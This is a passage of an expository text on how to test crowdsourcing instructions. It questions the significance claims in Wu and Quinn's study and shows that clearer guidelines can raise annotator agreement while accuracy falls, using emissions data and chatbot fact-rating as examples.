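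None of the seven versions was significantly more accurate than the one that broke all the advice. But only 15 people worked on each version, so a difference had to reach 32 percentage points to count as significant. Telling workers which tools to use raised accuracy by 30 points, and giving examples raised it by 20. Both of these versions dealt with a step that many workers had forgotten, which was to shorten a web address. They taught a method as well as stating the rules, in the sense used for the probability problems.

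The versions with tools and examples did significantly better than the one that made each question answerable without the others. Much of that difference comes from the latter's poor result, which was 20 points below the version that broke all the advice. Wu and Quinn also report that naming the tools was significantly better than explaining how they would judge the work, but their figures don't support this. The version with the explanation was only 3 points away from the one that broke all the advice. The gap between it and the version that named the tools therefore can't have been more than about 33 points, and a significant difference required 37.

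Workers could also read the instructions before deciding whether to take the task. The version that explained what would get work rejected had 199 words, compared with about 90 for the others, and the share of viewers who accepted the task was 45 percentage points lower than for the version that broke all the advice. Wu and Quinn attribute this to the length, although the warnings about losing pay may also have put people off. The workers who accepted may have differed from those who declined, which weakens the comparison. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing people the new instructions only after they have accepted the task, as Ho and colleagues did when they introduced the proofreading bonus.

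Asking workers whether instructions are clear is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In another part of their research, Wu and Quinn had workers rate screenshots of 135 real tasks. Average scores for vocabulary, order and description of the data were all about 4 out of 5. But the workers did not do the tasks, and people can misunderstand instructions that they find clear.

Clear instructions can spread a mistake. Companies can report Scope 2 emissions as a location-based figure, which uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid, or as a market-based figure, which reflects the electricity they have contracted to buy. Suppose half the annotators on a project choose each one, so that two of them agree 50% of the time. The project manager then adds an instruction to use the location-based figure, and 90% comply. Agreement rises to 82%, but if the project needs market-based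 figures, accuracy falls from 50% to 10%.

The manager could detect this only by comparing the annotators' answers with values established without the new guideline. Similarly, if people rating the factual accuracy of a chatbot's answers are told to trust answers with citations, their ratings could become much more consistent while they all approve the same false claims. But when a guideline covers a matter of choice, such as how formal a chatbot should sound, it partly defines the right answer, so greater agreement is better evidence that the guideline works.
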